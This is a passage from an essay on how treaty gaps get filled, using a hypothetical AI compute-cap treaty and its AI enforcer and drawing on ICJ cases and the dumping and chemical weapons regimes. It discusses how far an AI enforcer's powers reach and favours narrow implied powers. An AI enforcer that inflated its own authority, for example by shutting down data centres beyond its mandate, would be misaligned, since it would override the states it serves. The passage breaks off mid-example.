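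General principles of law, such as the one in *Golder*, are shared by national legal systems. The Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice listed them as a source of law in 1920, in part so that judges would not have to declare a *non liquet*. They include good faith and the rule that a party may not profit from its own wrong. These two would help the enforcer if B's developer disguised one run as several, but no general principle specifies a number of operations.

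Last, Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult supplementary material, above all the records of the negotiations, to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter can use this material to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to something manifestly absurd. In practice the records can have more influence than this, because an interpreter who looks for confirmation and finds none has to reconsider. Judges are wary of the records, which are often incomplete and contradictory. The British judge Lord Steyn said that "only a bull's eye counts," meaning that the records must point clearly to one answer.

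### From plain words to true silence

Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people communicate more than their words literally mean, allows a finer scale than ambiguity and gap, with five steps:

1. The words give the answer. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations breaks the cap.
2. The words give an answer once the reader has chosen between their meanings, as with "operations" at high or low precision.
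3. The words convey something they don't spell out, and a competent reader supplies it almost without noticing. Linguists call this an *explicature*. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lets a state choose a judge if the bench has none of its nationality, and lawyers read this as "if and only if".
4. The reader has to work out an unstated term from the whole document and the reason for writing it. Linguists call this an *implicature*, and lawyers an *implied term*. The duty not to commit genocide is an example.
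5. Nothing in the document or the admissible material supplies an answer. This is true silence.

As a rough guide, a few words added to remove doubt belong on the third step, and words that add to the parties' obligations belong on the fourth. For example, "A single run, whether or not the developer pauses it" belongs on the third. A would like to put further training on the third step too, but B would put it on the fifth.

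Telling the fourth step from the fifth is hard, and the international cases support a strict test for it. The interpreter first works out what the express terms mean and where they stop, then applies a heavy presumption that the treaty's silence implies no further term. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization observed about a patent treaty, "Sometimes the absence of something means simply that it is not there." To overcome the presumption, an implied term must not contradict the express terms, including their explicatures. It must also be necessary, either because the rest of the treaty makes it undeniable or because the treaty would otherwise fail. And it must add no more than is needed to fill the gap.

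What counts as necessary varies with the treaty. A human rights convention that its drafters meant to develop over decades leaves more room for implied terms than a technical agreement does. Parties can also rule out implied terms themselves. In the Indus Waters Treaty (1960), India and Pakistan agreed that nobody may read it as recognising or waiving, even by implication, any rights or claims beyond those it expressly covers. The compute treaty is narrow and technical, which counts against implied terms, but it has only two parties and concerns a technology that both knew would change.

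### The two gaps under this test

Adding further training to the cap would not contradict any express term, so A's case depends on whether the addition is necessary. Once the enforcer has dealt with paused runs, the cap still has some effect, though less than A wanted, because it stops a developer from training a model with 10^27 operations in one go. A could answer that this effect is too small to matter, and the history of the Claude Sonnet models, which improved mostly through later training, lends that answer some support. If the treaty's text and purpose were the only material, A might win.

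But the enforcer also has the negotiating record, in which A asked for further training to count and B refused. An implied term is supposed to be one that both parties must have intended, so B's refusal is enough to rule out A's implied term. It doesn't show that A accepted B's freedom to train further, because the judges in the Lotus case were right that a failed proposal doesn't prove agreement on the opposite. If the enforcer had provisionally counted further training under Article 31, the record would not confirm that reading, and the enforcer would have to return to the text.

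An arbitration tribunal went ahead anyway in a dispute between France and the United States. In 1978, Pan Am began flying passengers from the American West Coast to London, where they changed to a smaller aircraft for Paris. French police surrounded one of the planes on arrival and sent it back with everybody on board. The two countries' 1946 air services agreement allowed changes of aircraft within their own territory but was silent about changes in other countries. Two of the three arbitrators relied on the wider text, the negotiations and airline practice to find that the agreement allowed the change in London.

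Paul Reuter, the third arbitrator, dissented. He accepted that an interpreter may sometimes draw general principles from a treaty to fill a gap, but not where the gap resulted from "the conscious acceptance of an unresolved disagreement". In that case, he thought, the parties must have expected the existing general rules to apply until they reached a new agreement. Under those rules, the flights needed France's consent. Reuter's argument applies closely to the case of further training, except that here the existing rules favour the party that wants to act, because B needs no permission from A to train models on its own territory.

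A respectable reply to Reuter is that diplomats who use vague wording to cover a disagreement know somebody will probably have to interpret it, and a court hearing a dispute can't send the parties away because they were vague on purpose. This is a good argument about vague wording, but it is weaker where one party proposed a specific rule and the other rejected it, and weaker still if the interpreter can switch off a data centre.

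Merging is a better candidate, because nobody proposed a rule on it and the negotiating record is empty. If B's engineers had privately considered merging, their internal memos would not count as negotiating records, since A never had access to them. The text is more of an obstacle, because the cap applies to any *single* training run, and adding four runs together seems to contradict that word. A could say that the delegates wrote "single" to keep a country's unrelated models from being added up, and that four parts of one model are related. A clause counting a run spread over several data centres as one run would help A, despite B's *a contrario* argument, because it suggests that the parties didn't want developers to escape the cap by splitting up the work.

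Whether the implied term is *necessary* is then partly a question for engineers. If a merged model is nearly as capable as one trained in a single run with the same total, the cap hardly restrains anyone. If merging loses most of the benefit, the cap works well enough and the enforcer should not add a term. An AI enforcer might be able to test this, which most judges could not. If it found that merging worked well, the narrowest term that saves the cap would add runs together only where the developer planned from the start to merge them. B could still combine models that it had trained for separate reasons. A would find this unsatisfying, but the test allows only what is needed to save the treaty, and improving it is a matter for negotiation.

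### Climate duties and the right to strike

Two recent advisory opinions show how far the International Court of Justice is now willing to go in filling a treaty's gaps. In the first, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), some states argued that the climate treaties are *lex specialis*, a specific body of law that replaces more general rules, so states have no further obligations on climate change. The Court rejected this. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, explains that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or the parties clearly intended it to, and the Court found neither.

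The Court noted that the preambles to the climate treaties refer to other norms. It also did not treat the care with which states had negotiated the treaties as decisive. The parties knew what other law existed and could have written that they meant to displace it. The law journal CILJ adds that two articles of the Paris Agreement that might have replaced the ordinary rules on state responsibility left those rules in force.

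This gives A only limited help, because the Court treated the duties that survive in this way as separate from the Paris Agreement. The compute treaty's enforcer would gain no power over such duties, just as it would have none over an attack on A's power grid.

The second opinion is closer to gap-filling. Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organisations, but never mentions strikes. The ILO's supervisory committees gradually came to treat a right to strike as part of the convention. According to the law firm Littler, employers held that the silence was deliberate and left strikes to national governments, while workers held that freedom of association would mean little without a right to strike. In 2012 the disagreement stopped the ILO's main compliance committee from examining any cases. The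 ILO asked the Court for an opinion in 2023.

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) concluded by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The Court first said that a treaty's silence on an issue does not necessarily exclude it. It then found words that could cover strikes. Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and Article 10 defines these organisations by their aim of defending their members' interests. A strike is an activity with that aim. The convention lets national law limit its guarantees for the armed forces and the police, and requires unions to respect the law of the land, but does not exclude strikes. The Court took the convention's purpose from its preamble to be freedom of association as a means to better working conditions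 and sustained progress, and protecting strikes suited that purpose.

A significant majority of the parties accepted the committees' view, but enough states objected that the Court could not find an agreement in state practice. The Government of Japan (2024), for example, argued that the right to strike fell outside Convention No. 87. The Court found more support in two human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects that right. Nearly all parties to the convention had joined at least one of the covenants. Four had joined neither, and the Court examined how each had behaved. It had no indication that Saint Lucia, one of the four, had ever objected to the committees' view, and it counted this silence towards a common understanding.

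The employers' best argument came from the negotiating record. While preparing the convention, the ILO's secretariat asked governments about strikes by public officials. Several replied that strikes were a separate subject, and the secretariat left out any provision on the point. The Court called this record inconclusive. It noted that most of the answers concerned only public officials, and held that the drafters had left the general question open.

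Judge Peter Tomka disagreed. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), he thought the record "leaves little doubt" that the drafters never meant to include the right, and accused the majority of cherry-picking. According to UN News (2026), he also thought the convention protects the formation and internal running of organisations but no specific form of collective economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion an exercise in "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Vice-President Julia Sebutinde voted with the majority but considered the text so clear that the Court did not need the record.

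Even people who like the result doubt the method. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees that excluding strikes would make the convention's main aim illusory, but wants reasoning that rests more firmly on state consent. A post on Völkerrechtsblog raises the concern that other courts will copy the method by first reaching the answer they want from the text and purpose, then declaring the negotiating record inconclusive. An AI enforcer could do this too, and might do it in every case if its developers trained it on the opinion.

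A could cite the opinion as proof that the Court fills silences from a treaty's purpose, but the two cases differ in three ways. The Court read strikes into the broad word "activities", whereas the compute treaty has no general word that might cover merging. The compute treaty's record is also much more specific, because A proposed the exact rule it now wants to imply. Finally, the Court could rely on what most of more than a hundred parties thought, while a treaty between A and B has no majority unless they agree.

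The Court also expressly left open the content of the right to strike, its scope and the conditions for using it, so governments and the ILO can go on arguing about notice periods and essential services. An enforcer could not stop there, because if it decided that further training "counts", it would have to determine at once how much counts and from what date.

### Two refusals

The Court has also declined to fill gaps in a treaty. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania guaranteed human rights and set out a procedure for disputes. Each side would appoint one member of a three-person commission, and the two sides would agree on the third. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the United Nations Secretary-General to appoint the third member. When Western governments complained of human rights violations, the three states refused to appoint anybody.

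The treaties did not say outright that a state had to appoint its member of the commission. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (1950), the Court held in March that it did, since the procedure could not work otherwise. The three states still refused. In July the Court held, by eleven votes to two, that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member so that a commission of two could begin work. The treaties gave him that power for a disagreement over the third member, and the Court saw a party's refusal to take part as a different and much more serious problem. It said its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". Judge John Read, dissenting, replied that this destroyed the only effective guarantee of the rights in the treaties. He was probably right about the effect, as no commission ever met.

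The *South West Africa* judgment of 1966 is harsher. South Africa had governed the territory, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations that obliged it to promote the inhabitants' well-being. Ethiopia and Liberia, two former members of the League, sued South Africa for imposing apartheid there. They argued that, with the League gone, nobody could enforce these duties in court if its former members could not. The judges divided seven to seven, and the president's casting vote defeated the claim. The majority held that individual League members had never had a legal right to enforce those parts of the mandate, and that rights "cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". It described the argument as a request to fill gaps to give the mandate its maximum effect, and refused because this would mean revising the mandate.

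Many states, particularly in Africa, thought this a disgrace, and the General Assembly ended the mandate three months later. In 1971 the Court advised that the Assembly had been entitled to do so. The mandate had no provision for ending it over a serious breach, but general international law gives a right to end a treaty on that ground, and the mandate's silence did not exclude that right. This time the Court relied on a rule that already existed outside the text, so it did not have to invent one from the text's aims.

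Both refusals concerned how a treaty is enforced. The Court was willing to imply a duty to appoint a commissioner, and later a duty not to commit genocide, but it would not give the Secretary-General a new power of appointment or give Ethiopia and Liberia a right to sue. Courts have been more willing to imply powers for international organisations. Under the Court's approach in these cases, even if the treaty's purpose showed that B must not merge its models, the enforcer would still need an express power to stop the merger, as it would under the Lotus judgment.

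### Which purpose, and how broad

This assumes that the enforcer knows what the treaty is for, but treaties often have several conflicting aims. The 1946 whaling convention was meant both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. When Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, Australia emphasised conservation and Japan emphasised sustainable use. In 2014 the Court said that these aims justified neither a narrow nor a broad reading of the exception for scientific whaling, and decided the case on other grounds. The compute treaty has the same problem, because A and B wanted to slow the most powerful AI systems, but each also wanted to keep developing AI below the cap. The United States Supreme Court once wrote that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". This is even more true of treaties, since a state often agrees to sign because of the limits on the treaty's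 aim.

Even a single aim can have different implications depending on how broadly one states it. If the aim is to limit each training run, neither further training nor merging matters. If it is to limit the computation behind each model, both count, and so might the operations one model uses to write training data for another, which neither delegation mentioned. If the aim is to prevent dangerous capabilities, then as algorithms improve, the enforcer would logically stop some runs well under 10^26 operations, and the cap itself starts to look like an obstacle to the treaty's purpose. Each description fairly summarizes what the two states were doing, so an enforcer can reach almost any answer by choosing among them.

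The strict test for implied terms limits the damage, because the enforcer can't contradict the cap and has to stop adding terms once the treaty works. But whether a treaty "works" depends on its purpose, so the result still depends on how the enforcer describes that purpose.

Drafters could reduce the problem by stating their aims fully. A and B could write that they want to limit the total computation behind any one model, say which aim prevails in a conflict, and name the freedoms that the aim doesn't override, instead of writing a preamble about safety and cooperation. The special rules of interpretation that *Treaty-Following AI* contemplates would be a natural place to do this. That proposal relies on a "stable, and certified referent text" for agents to follow, and an account of the purpose that the enforcer invents has not been certified.

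A full statement of aims would help most with merging. If the treaty's stated aim were to limit the total computation behind each model, the enforcer would have a good reason to add the four runs together, even though nobody at the talks had heard of merging. The statement would help much less with further training. B's delegation would see that the same sentence gives A the clause B had just refused, and would either strike it out or insist on a vaguer one.

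## Forbidding whatever the treaty does not authorise

Under a prohibitive default, the enforcer checks whether A and B have authorised merging. If they haven't, B needs A's agreement to go ahead. The enforcer does not have to work out what the compute treaty is for, or whether merging defeats the cap.

A and B would have to redraft the treaty first. Its only rule is a cap, which authorises nothing, so an enforcer that forbade everything unauthorised would have to stop a student from training a toy model on a laptop. The parties would need a general ban on training and a list of exceptions that started with single runs of up to 10^26 operations and left out further training and merging.

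States might accept this because some mistakes are permanent. One attraction of the permissive default was that A and B could correct the enforcer's mistakes by amending the treaty, but an amendment comes too late if the enforcer has allowed a technique that produces a system nobody can control. When the enforcer holds up a harmless technique, B loses some time while A's experts study it.

Suppose an unforeseen technique has a probability p of doing irreversible harm, at a cost H, and that delaying a harmless technique costs D. Permitting first has an expected cost of pH. Forbidding first costs (1 − p)D, provided the parties' examination catches the dangerous techniques. So forbidding is better when

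p / (1 − p) > D / H

If the harm would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, forbidding first is better once the chance of harm exceeds about one in 10,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a low limit on training compute for much the same reason. Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

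The argument may prove too much, because a large enough H would justify forbidding nearly anything. It also assumes that the delay ends. If A never agrees, B loses the technique's whole value.

There is a second argument, about information. B's engineers will probably understand a new technique before A's do, and under a permissive default they gain by keeping quiet. If B needs authorisation, it has to describe the technique to get it. This is a penalty default that keeps working after signature, so it can draw out information about techniques that nobody had imagined during the talks. (B could still use the technique secretly, so A would need some way to detect that.)

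### Two treaties on dumping at sea

States have tried both kinds of list for waste dumped at sea. The London Convention of 1972 (NOAA's text of the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*) bans dumping listed substances, including mercury, crude oil and radioactive waste. A second list names substances that need a special permit, and everything else needs a general permit. But each government issues its own permits, so a state that wants to dump something new mostly needs its own approval.

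The *London Dumping Protocol* (1996), in the IEA Database Project's text, reverses the list by requiring states to prohibit the dumping of any waste except the seven kinds in Annex 1, such as dredged mud, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships. Even those need a permit, which the authorities must refuse if nobody knows enough about the waste to assess its effects. The Protocol therefore bans a new kind of waste as soon as it exists, and the state that wants to dump it can't lift the ban alone.

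In an emergency, a state may permit otherwise forbidden dumping if there is an unacceptable threat to health, safety or the sea and no other feasible solution, but it must first consult the countries the dumping is likely to harm. The compute treaty would need a similar exception in case a developer had to retrain a model urgently to remove a dangerous flaw.

### Carbon dioxide under the seabed

Engineers can capture carbon dioxide from a power station or cement works and inject it into rock deep under the seabed. The Protocol counts storage in the seabed as dumping, and Annex 1 did not originally include carbon dioxide, so the treaty prohibited a way of slowing climate change. Carbon dioxide left in the air also makes the sea, which the treaty was meant to protect, more acidic. The parties therefore couldn't assume that forbidding the new technique was the safe choice.

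The parties dealt with storage quickly. They amended Annex 1 on 2 November 2006, and the change took effect on 10 February 2007, as the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, announced in *New international rules to allow storage of carbon dioxide (CO2)* (2007). The 100 days between those dates are the standard period for changes to the annex. Two-thirds of the parties voting at a meeting can adopt a change, and it then binds every party that does not object in time. The new entry covers only injection into rock under the seabed, and the gas must consist overwhelmingly of carbon dioxide.

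Exports have taken far longer. Article 6 forbids states to send waste to other countries for dumping, so a country without suitable rock of its own couldn't ship its carbon dioxide to Norway. The parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports on 30 October 2009. But because Article 6 is in the body of the Protocol, the amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, or 37 of 55. The Dutch government's treaty database lists sixteen acceptances, from Norway in July 2011 to Japan in December 2025 (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*). Germany's parliament approved the amendment in March 2026, according to the Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler* (2026). More than sixteen years after its adoption, the amendment is still not in force. Four states accepted it in 2025, and at that rate the remaining 21 acceptances would take about five more years.

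In 2019 the parties got round the delay by passing a resolution, proposed by Norway with Dutch and British support, that lets willing states apply the amendment provisionally. IEAGHG's *The Adopted Provisional Application of the London Protocol's CCS Export Amendment* (2020) reproduces the resolution, which affirms that such exports "will not be in breach of article 6". *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) reports that by November 2025 twelve states had signed up and there were ten bilateral agreements. Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project that relies on the resolution, was already operating.

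This was a sensible compromise, but it would have been hard for an AI enforcer to apply. The enforcer would have had to decide whether a resolution passed at one meeting could release states from an article that they can formally amend only with the agreement of two-thirds of all the parties. If it had wrongly decided that the resolution could not, it would have turned back the ships.

Changing the rules for the same gas under the same treaty took 100 days in one case and has taken more than sixteen years in the other, mainly because one rule was in an annex and the other in an article. Putting their list of permitted training in an annex wouldn't help A and B much, though. In a treaty with two parties, two-thirds means both, so A could veto every addition to the list.

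### Where the ban stops

The Protocol's ban covers disposal at sea, but not placing matter there for another purpose, as long as this is not contrary to the Protocol's aims. A company that scatters iron to feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide, isn't trying to get rid of the iron. So the ban may not apply, depending on whether the scattering is judged contrary to those aims, and a prohibitive default was supposed to avoid judgements about the treaty's purpose.

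The parties responded in 2013 with an amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the ocean. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that the amendment restricts only the activities listed in a new annex, which so far are limited to ocean fertilisation. The parties had therefore added a permissive list to a prohibitive treaty. Only nine parties had accepted the amendment by November 2025, and Dixon reports a debate about whether the parties can add further techniques before it is in force.

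Merging could escape a general ban on training in the same way. B would say that averaging the numbers in four finished models is not training. A ban on *creating* a model by any method would cover the merger, but it would also prohibit a developer from making a smaller copy of a model to run on a phone, so the treaty would need more exceptions.

### Banning by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 solves the problem of lists by counting every toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, explains this rule in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.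 The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide inspections but do not define what it bans. Chlorine shows why it is useful for the ban to reach beyond the schedules. It appears on none of them, and industry uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, none of the negotiators believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again after the First World War. The ban still covers it if somebody releases it to hurt people. The post describes the treaty's "default condition" as prohibition, but adds that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the test of purpose.

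The OPCW asks what the owner wants the chemical for and compares the answer with purposes that the parties wrote down. Unlike an enforcer that uses purposive gap-filling, it does not have to decide what the convention as a whole is meant to achieve.

A and B could likewise ban all training except for listed purposes, such as medicine, weather forecasting and commercial software. The test of quantity would help with narrow systems, since the enforcer would have reason to question a developer who claims to be building a weather model but uses a hundred times the normal computation. It would help much less with general-purpose models. A water company that stores chlorine probably wants it for treating water, but a model trained to write commercial software can often also write software for attacking a power grid, and the enforcer can't tell from the amount of computation which use the owner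 intends.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies a prohibitive default to AI itself. It was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would forbid states to develop such AI by any means and create an International Superintelligence Agency to run the treaty. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration.

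Its rules on training run from prohibition to freedom:

- It bans runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the compute treaty's cap, and further training of more than 10^23.
- A state must report a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it starts, and the agency may refuse it.
- Runs of less than 10^22 operations need no approval.

The draft also has default rules for when the agency itself is silent. If the agency doesn't respond to a report within thirty days, the state may go ahead, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

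Under the draft, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming for superintelligence. Another article lets states use sabotage or military attack, as a last resort, against activities with that aim. The same assumption would apply to a hospital that trained a model over the limits to read scans, unless the agency had authorised the run.

The draft handles the compute treaty's problems fairly well. It counts low-precision operations by a stated formula and sets a separate limit for further training, so A would have the clause that B refused. Its treatment of merging is less clear. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's internal numbers by searching or learning, and simply averaging those numbers involves neither. But it also restricts research into better methods of building frontier models, and the agency decides which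 research to ban.

The treaty leaves many details to annexes that are mostly unwritten. These details include the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment, and the methods for monitoring training runs and chip factories. A conference of all the parties would adopt and revise the annexes on the recommendation of a fifteen-member executive council.

Some of the most important limits can change faster than that. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters it monitors and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus or, failing that, by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change what every party may train. An exception for a particular activity,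 such as medical technology, requires approval from two-thirds of the council. Changing the purpose of an article requires every party's agreement.

This would avoid a wait like the one over carbon dioxide exports, but states would have to accept limits they hadn't voted for. In their related proposal, Scher and colleagues start with only the United States and China on the council, partly because a small group can change the rules more easily. They concede that their agreement would prevent some beneficial AI and might cause sensitive information to leak.

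### Silence about the enforcer's powers

A treaty may also be silent about what its enforcer can do. International organisations face this problem regularly, and the International Court of Justice has a rule for it. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the question fell outside the WHO's activities (*Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996).

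The Court relied on the *principle of speciality*, under which an international organisation, unlike a state, has no general competence and has only the powers that states give it for a particular purpose. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects would be the same whether or not an attack was lawful, so its work did not depend on the answer. Its constitution also lets it take "all necessary action" towards the highest possible level of health, but that clause was not enough either. The majority vote to ask the question made no difference, because a proper vote can't give an organisation a power that its constitution withholds.

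The principle is less strict about how an organisation does its assigned job. The Court quoted a 1927 opinion that the commission managing shipping on the Danube had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them fully unless the statute restricted them.

Organisations can also have *implied powers*, which no text mentions. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The Charter did not address whether the organisation could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court held unanimously that it could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the victim's. The United Nations sends its staff into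 dangerous places, and they can't work independently if they have to rely on their own governments for protection. The Court held that the organisation has the powers essential to its duties, even if the Charter doesn't state them.

Judge Green Hackworth dissented and argued for a narrower test. *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* quotes his view that implied powers must flow from express ones and be necessary for exercising them. The majority started from the organisation's duties, which are much broader than its listed powers. Hackworth's test seems safer for an AI enforcer that can switch off data centres, because the enforcer could judge almost any power essential to fulfilling a broadly worded duty.

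The WHO judged its own powers first, and the Court corrected it before anything had happened. An AI enforcer would also judge its own powers, but it might shut down B's data centre before anyone could review the decision, so if it is unsure whether it has a power, it should assume that it does not.

### Permissive to B, prohibitive to the enforcer

The compute treaty can therefore have one default for the states and the opposite default for the enforcer, much as the Lotus judgment left states free to act at home but not to enforce their law abroad. For example, the treaty could keep its original permissive default for A and B and add a clause that lets the enforcer read the electricity meters at each data centre and cut the power to any that is carrying out a run above the cap.

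If B's developer starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, the treaty prohibits the run and the clause authorises the response, so the enforcer cuts the power. If the developer trains a finished model further or merges four models, B has broken no rule and the enforcer leaves it alone.

Suppose the developer has its own generators, so cutting the mains supply doesn't stop the oversized run. B is plainly in breach. The enforcer may be able to disable the chips remotely, but the clause doesn't mention this. A would argue that the power is essential to the enforcer's duty, and the 1949 majority might have had some sympathy with that argument. It fails Hackworth's test, because disabling chips is a separate power that the enforcer doesn't need in order to cut the mains. The enforcer should report the breach and let A and B decide what to do.

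The defaults stay separate even if the parties also adopt the general ban. Suppose the ban covers creating a model by any method and makes no exception for merging. B would then break the treaty by merging its models. The enforcer could declare a breach but do nothing more, because the clause still allows it to cut the power only for a run above the cap.

The draft superintelligence treaty comes closer to the opposite arrangement, with strict limits on states and a good deal of freedom for the agency. Its list of verification methods is expressly open-ended. It also requires operators to switch off AI hardware whenever the agency can't adequately verify how they are using it. That rule would cover a developer who disconnects the meters, which the compute treaty's clause does not. A and B could copy the shutdown rule without the open-ended list, and B might well agree, because its developers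 could avoid a shutdown by leaving the meters connected.

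## Enforcing only what was agreed

Under a permissive, purposive or prohibitive default, either A or B gets the outcome it wanted on further training. Neither state won that point at the talks, and they reached a treaty because neither had to concede it.

If the parties can predict how an enforcer will fill a gap, leaving the gap amounts to agreeing to that answer. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) makes this point about contracts. Each party may want the agreed terms to bind while it keeps a veto over the rest, but it can't have both if the default always supplies a definite term. A and B might then lose the whole treaty because they disagree about the default.

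Leaving a gap open also gives the parties a chance to settle it in later talks. Ben-Shahar draws on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Roughly, two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions can't keep disagreeing, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence. So if a disagreement lasts, either the parties started from different assumptions or they can't convincingly share what they know. B's developers may have measured how much a model gains from further training, while A has no reason yet to trust their figures. A year of inspections could change that. But if the enforcer has already ruled for B, B has little reason to keep talking.

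### The opinion on nuclear weapons

The usual modern example of a *non liquet* is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The United Nations General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". (The Court turned away the World Health Organization's similar question on the same day, but the Assembly's competence includes disarmament.)

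Some governments objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that states needed authorisation. They cited the Lotus judgment and the Court's 1986 statement on levels of armaments, and argued that states could use nuclear weapons unless someone proved that this was prohibited. Others replied that the Lotus judgment did not apply in such different circumstances, and that the 1986 statement was about possessing arms, not using them. The Court did not settle the argument because it thought the burden of proof made little difference. The nuclear powers that appeared before it accepted, or did not dispute, that the laws of war restricted them.

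The Court then looked for both kinds of rule. The judges agreed unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, they also found no comprehensive and universal prohibition on them. The Court then applied the general laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and unnecessary suffering. It thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules and held that using them would generally be unlawful. But it also recognised each state's right to survival, and noted that many states had relied on nuclear deterrence for years. It therefore could not "conclude definitively" whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake.

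The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this finding, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. Bekker (1997) notes in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* that no president had used a casting vote in an advisory case before. The seven opponents disagreed with one another. Judge Shigeru Oda thought the Court should not have taken the case, while three others had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive prohibition. IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, therefore counts the vote on general illegality as ten to four. That count suits the group's cause, but the group is right that the tie hid a good deal of agreement.

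Judge Rosalyn Higgins, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996), objects to the *non liquet* itself. She argues that the law of self-defence and the laws of war are both well developed, and that a judge's job is to decide which rule prevails when two conflict. *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (1999) likewise calls the result a false *non liquet*, because the Court declined to rank the two interests before it. This is a good criticism of the opinion, but it has less force against an enforcer that declines to rule on further training, because A and B made no rules on the subject that could conflict.

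### Whether a court must always answer

Hersch Lauterpacht, a British jurist who became a judge of the Court, held that international courts may never declare a *non liquet*. According to Scobbie's *The Theorist as Judge*, Lauterpacht thought that law exists to secure order and fails if a rule can stay in dispute for ever. He saw every legal rule as somewhat abstract until a judge applies it to a case, so he regarded filling in the missing detail as part of a judge's ordinary work. Where no treaty or custom covered a case, the judge could use general principles of law.

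In 1959 the Australian legal scholar Julius Stone denied that courts were forbidden to leave a question unanswered. A court that must answer where there is no rule has to make one, and Stone thought the supposed duty to do so lacked support in "any evidence yet offered". *Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* (1996) quotes this in defence of the nuclear weapons opinion, on which Vladlen Vereshchetin had voted with the majority. He compared the ban on nuclear weapons to a building left unfinished because many of the builders objected to completing it, and thought that states had to finish the ban themselves.

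States have often required tribunals to decide even when the law is silent or unclear. The model rules for arbitration that the International Law Commission approved in 1958 forbid a tribunal to declare a *non liquet* because the law is silent or obscure, and a 1965 convention on investment disputes has a similar rule. Germany and Switzerland went further in a 1921 arbitration treaty, which required the tribunal to apply the principles it thought *should* govern international law if treaties, custom and general principles were inadequate. Lauterpacht's supporters can cite these texts as evidence of a general rule. The texts also support Stone's position, because parties who want judges to make law for them can say so in writing, which A and B did not do.

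Even Lauterpacht allowed an exception, writing in a passage Vereshchetin quotes that "apparent indecision" in an advisory opinion may be better than "a deceptive clarity" that hides how difficult the question is. But an advisory opinion doesn't settle a dispute between parties, and Vereshchetin conceded that the practice of courts and arbitrators gives little support for a *non liquet* in cases that do. An AI enforcer is in the harder position, because it must either leave a data centre's power on or cut it off.

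The enforcer can avoid most of this difficulty by ruling only on its own powers. It refuses A's request to cut the power because A can't point to an agreed term, and it leaves open whether B may train further. The Court similarly left Colombia and Peru to work out what to do about Haya de la Torre. This leaves the dispute between A and B unresolved, and Lauterpacht would object to that.

### The defendant's own version

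When a contract is incomplete, American courts usually either fill the gaps and enforce the whole contract or decide that the parties never made one. Ben-Shahar proposes an intermediate rule for gaps that the parties left because they couldn't agree. A party could enforce the contract if it accepted, on each open point, the reasonable terms most favourable to the other side.

His main example is a lease that leaves out the rent, where similar properties cost between $3,000 and $5,000 a month:

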